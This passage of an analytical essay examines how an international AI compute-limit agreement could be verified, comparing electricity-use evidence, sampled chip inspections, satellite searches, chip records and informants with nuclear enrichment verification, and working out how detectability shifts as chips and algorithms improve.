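Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, which is roughly the share of all chips used in it. Shavit considered a run of about 10^25 FLOP hidden among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of it ending, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

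Using fewer chips for longer does very little to help an operator evade chip inspections, because inspectors then have more chances to pick each chip. Shavit estimated that it raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%. But it works well against power evidence. Spreading a run of 10^26 FLOP over a year instead of three months cuts its load from 17 MW to 4 MW.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described how states could account for AI chips, mostly with methods from nuclear arms control. He discussed electricity only for chip factories, where instruments on the machines or their power systems could show whether a factory was making more chips than it reported. This resembles the CIA's calculation for Verkh-Neyvinsk, except that the inspectors would know which machines they were metering. To find undeclared data centres, he suggested satellites,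 purchase records, informants and challenge inspections, which are visits to resolve a suspicion about a particular place.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, uses power consumption as evidence, but only inside known data centres. Inspectors would compare the chips' power draw with what the declared work should need. Chips that drew too much power, or declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, could be signs of hidden work. Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing instead of electricity because electricity has many other uses.

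These measurements would be imprecise. To keep the errors small, governments might need one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. At New Carlisle, which has about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, even a 5% error would be about 50 MW, enough to hide three simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Work from 2026 aims to make measurements more informative, but again only at known sites. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, simulated a meter that detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is about checking an operator's declarations against the current that feeds the chips, and cites recordings from an Nvidia H200 running training hidden inside declared inference.

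Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five include monitoring electricity consumption to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues' proposal is not one of the five.

### Searching for a hidden data centre by its load

Scher and colleagues describe such a search for secret data centres in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a draft treaty. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and they think it unlikely that any large one today gets its power through buried lines. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues also say that governments can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. The Soviet Union, however,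 treated the electricity supply of the Urals as a secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an analyst searching electricity records would have to sort through. The analyst would look for high, steady loads, as in a search for centrifuge plants.

| Hidden site | Load | Known data centres of at least that size worldwide | Other users with similar loads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
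| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the US alone |

The counts of data centres are probably too low, because they miss many in China and many that companies run for their own use. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that generating power on site, which keeps an operator out of the records, may soon look normal as governments encourage data centres to supply their own power.

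They give no probability that electricity records would reveal a hidden site. The nearest figure comes from satellite images. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer spotted every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A 10 MW data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres, so it gives off about 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, as much as a diffusion plant like Portsmouth. A row of cooling towers is unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

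Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, or roughly 10 to 100 MW.

### How enrichment and AI training differ

Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes a fixed amount of work, about 4,750 SWU, which modern centrifuges can do in a year on 27 kW. A training run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year needs about 150 times as much power, so a limit at that level is easier to police from outside than a ban on enrichment. This advantage depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size would draw only about 42 kW over a year. They would also monitor any group of 16 or more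 H100s, and 16 H100s would draw around 16 kW.

A bigger difference is that advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processor chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Centrifuges have no such bottleneck if Kemp is right that nearly every state could build a basic one. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to get its chips from a known factory. This makes chips easier to track, but it doesn't make electricity consumption better evidence of cheating.

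Innocent uses are a bigger problem for checking AI agreements than for detecting secret uranium enrichment. A company can easily explain a building full of chips, whereas Iran struggled to explain 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain. Baker and colleagues say that going from locating a data centre to knowing its use is a large step. An agreement could help by requiring operators to declare every large site, so that any undeclared one would be a violation whatever its use.

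Operators can also split the work between sites. An enricher loses little by doing this, but chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. An H100 can send about 900 gigabytes a second to other chips, compared with 64 for the consumer chip in Shavit's comparison. He says that training over slow connections may be possible but would be substantially slower and more expensive. Better methods for training over slow connections would reduce these penalties.

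Finally, enrichment leaves material behind. Uranium on a fur hat from Tomsk was enough to show what kind of plant was there, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. A hidden data centre gives off heat, as well as noise and vibration that instruments can detect only from nearby. Evidence from electricity use therefore matters more for AI than it did for uranium, though it is no more precise.

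Electricity consumption also measures only the amount of computing, and two models that used the same electricity can differ greatly in what they can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check, with AI, where nobody has comparable methods for detecting harm in advance.

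### How long a limit stays visible

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four of the eight proposals set a limit on training. Aguirre would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, as would Miotti and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban them above 10^25, and Scher and colleagues above 10^24. The next table compares what each limit would mean for power evidence and for Shavit's inspections. The loads are scaled from the 17 MW run. The inspection figures come from applying Shavit's formula to the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, with the same 90% chance of detection and 1,000 chips per inspector.

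| Limit (FLOP) | Load of a three-month run | Load of a year-long run | Chips to check each year | Inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^27 | 170 MW | 42 MW | 1,500 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 17 MW | 4.2 MW | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 1.7 MW | 0.42 MW | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^24 | 0.17 MW | 0.042 MW | 1.5 million | 1,500 |

Shavit's method gives this chance of detection only for runs that reach about twice the limit. It also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips.

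Only a run at the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, draws more than 10 MW whether it takes three months or a year. If chips become 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year, the load of the three-month run falls below 10 MW in about ten years. If the agreement is meant to prevent a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today, and algorithms also improve threefold a year, the load needed to reach that capability in a three-month run falls below 10 MW in about two years. For a year-long run, it does so in about one year.

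The best argument for power evidence is that governments may care most about the largest projects. Baker and colleagues think nobody can prevent a specific capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced developers, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. The leading sites have been growing faster than their chips have improved, so the projects that matter most on this view are also the easiest to see.

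Power evidence suits an agreement to supervise AI development better than one to halt it. The largest sites keep getting bigger because companies compete without a limit. If governments froze training at 10^26 FLOP, nobody could lawfully run a larger project, and a cheater would need less power every year to break the rule.

Electricity use could help check a limit on speed for longer than a limit on total FLOP, because an operator can't get around a speed limit by running the system for more time. Aguirre would cap a system at 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s by Shavit's figure for 16-bit numbers, or roughly 100 MW. Better chips would still shrink the load, but if their efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, a system at the cap would take about eight years to fall below 10 MW.

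Sampled inspections get more expensive too. The number of chips to check rises in proportion to the world's computing power, and also as the limit falls. Suppose computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has at the largest data centres, and governments cut the limit threefold a year to keep up with improving algorithms. The number of chips to check would then grow about tenfold a year, and the 15 inspectors needed for a limit of 10^26 would become about 1,500 after two years. Shavit expected the number of checks to grow, but thought that runs near the frontier would remain detectable with few samples. Unlike with satellite searches, a government can solve this problem by spending more money.

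### Chip records, inspections and informants

Because chips come from so few factories, governments could record each one as it is made and follow it through packaging, sale, installation and destruction. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips against their recorded locations. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this worked for every new chip, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement started.

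The existing chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners. A single operator holding them all could do about sixty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Uranium accounts that start late have the same problem. Podvig's margin of error for Soviet weapons uranium is 120 tonnes, which equals 4,800 lots of 25 kg.

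Inspections work best at places that operators have declared. Baker found that the strongest inspection system in each of three types of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. But the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Other sources exposed the secret programmes, or governments abandoned them, before they produced weapons. States then gave the IAEA wider powers to look beyond declared sites. An AI agreement that relied on sensors in known data centres would repeat the mistake of concentrating on declared sites.

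Inspectors looking elsewhere need a lead, which electricity records or satellite images could provide. Satellite images can also be used to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists compared images with commercial announcements for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for the Colossus site in Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match what was happening at the sites.

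People have been at least as useful as instruments in exposing secret uranium enrichment. A tailor located the Tomsk plant, and an exile group publicly named Natanz. Baker and colleagues propose formal programmes for employees to report violations privately, with regular meetings so that a government could not easily silence them. Large AI projects have many possible witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Hiding a data centre underground or under water would add to the number of witnesses, because the company would have to hire specialists to build it. Staff reports and chip records could also expose a training run split among many small sites, which satellites and inspectors would struggle to find.

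A state could limit the secret to a few people, as Iran reportedly did at Fordow. AI systems may also take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could come forward. Baker and colleagues think these methods are ready to use but may not be reliable, and that operators could probably get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make much more progress. They recommend combining several methods, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

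### Lowering the threshold over time

In 2023 Baker and Shavit both suggested updating the rules as AI became more efficient. Baker wrote that a compute limit should ideally change to keep covering high-risk development. Shavit suggested gradually extending enforcement to smaller amounts of specialised computing.

The same could apply to power. An agreement might require every data centre above 10 MW to register and accept meters, and then lower that figure each year. If chips improve 1.34-fold and algorithms threefold each year, the threshold would have to fall about fourfold a year to keep covering the same capability. It would be 2.5 MW after one year, 0.6 MW after two and 0.15 MW after three. Soon after, it would reach 0.1 MW, where there are already 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres. Registration would also cover many universities and ordinary companies. Baker and colleagues deliberately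 left small-scale computing out of their design to avoid that kind of intrusion.

Nobody knows how fast the threshold should fall either. Across the range of estimates for chips and algorithms, it would be between about 0.05 and 0.23 MW after three years. If the parties lowered it too slowly, they would miss dangerous runs, and if they lowered it too fast, they would impose meters on thousands of harmless sites. They would also have to agree on estimates of methods that each company has reason to keep secret.

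Baker and colleagues mention the burdensome alternative of slowing the progress itself through rules on making and buying AI hardware, and perhaps on large experiments with algorithms. That would keep any threshold useful for longer, but it would require governments to check research, which has a much smaller physical footprint than a data centre.

The nuclear record suggests that the legal form of the threshold also matters. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt changes such as new inspection technology by majority vote. Wider inspections needed ratification by national legislatures, took years longer to adopt and still apply in fewer countries. If an AI treaty put the power threshold in its main text, each reduction might need ratification. If the threshold had to fall fourfold each year, a two-year delay would leave it sixteen times too high.
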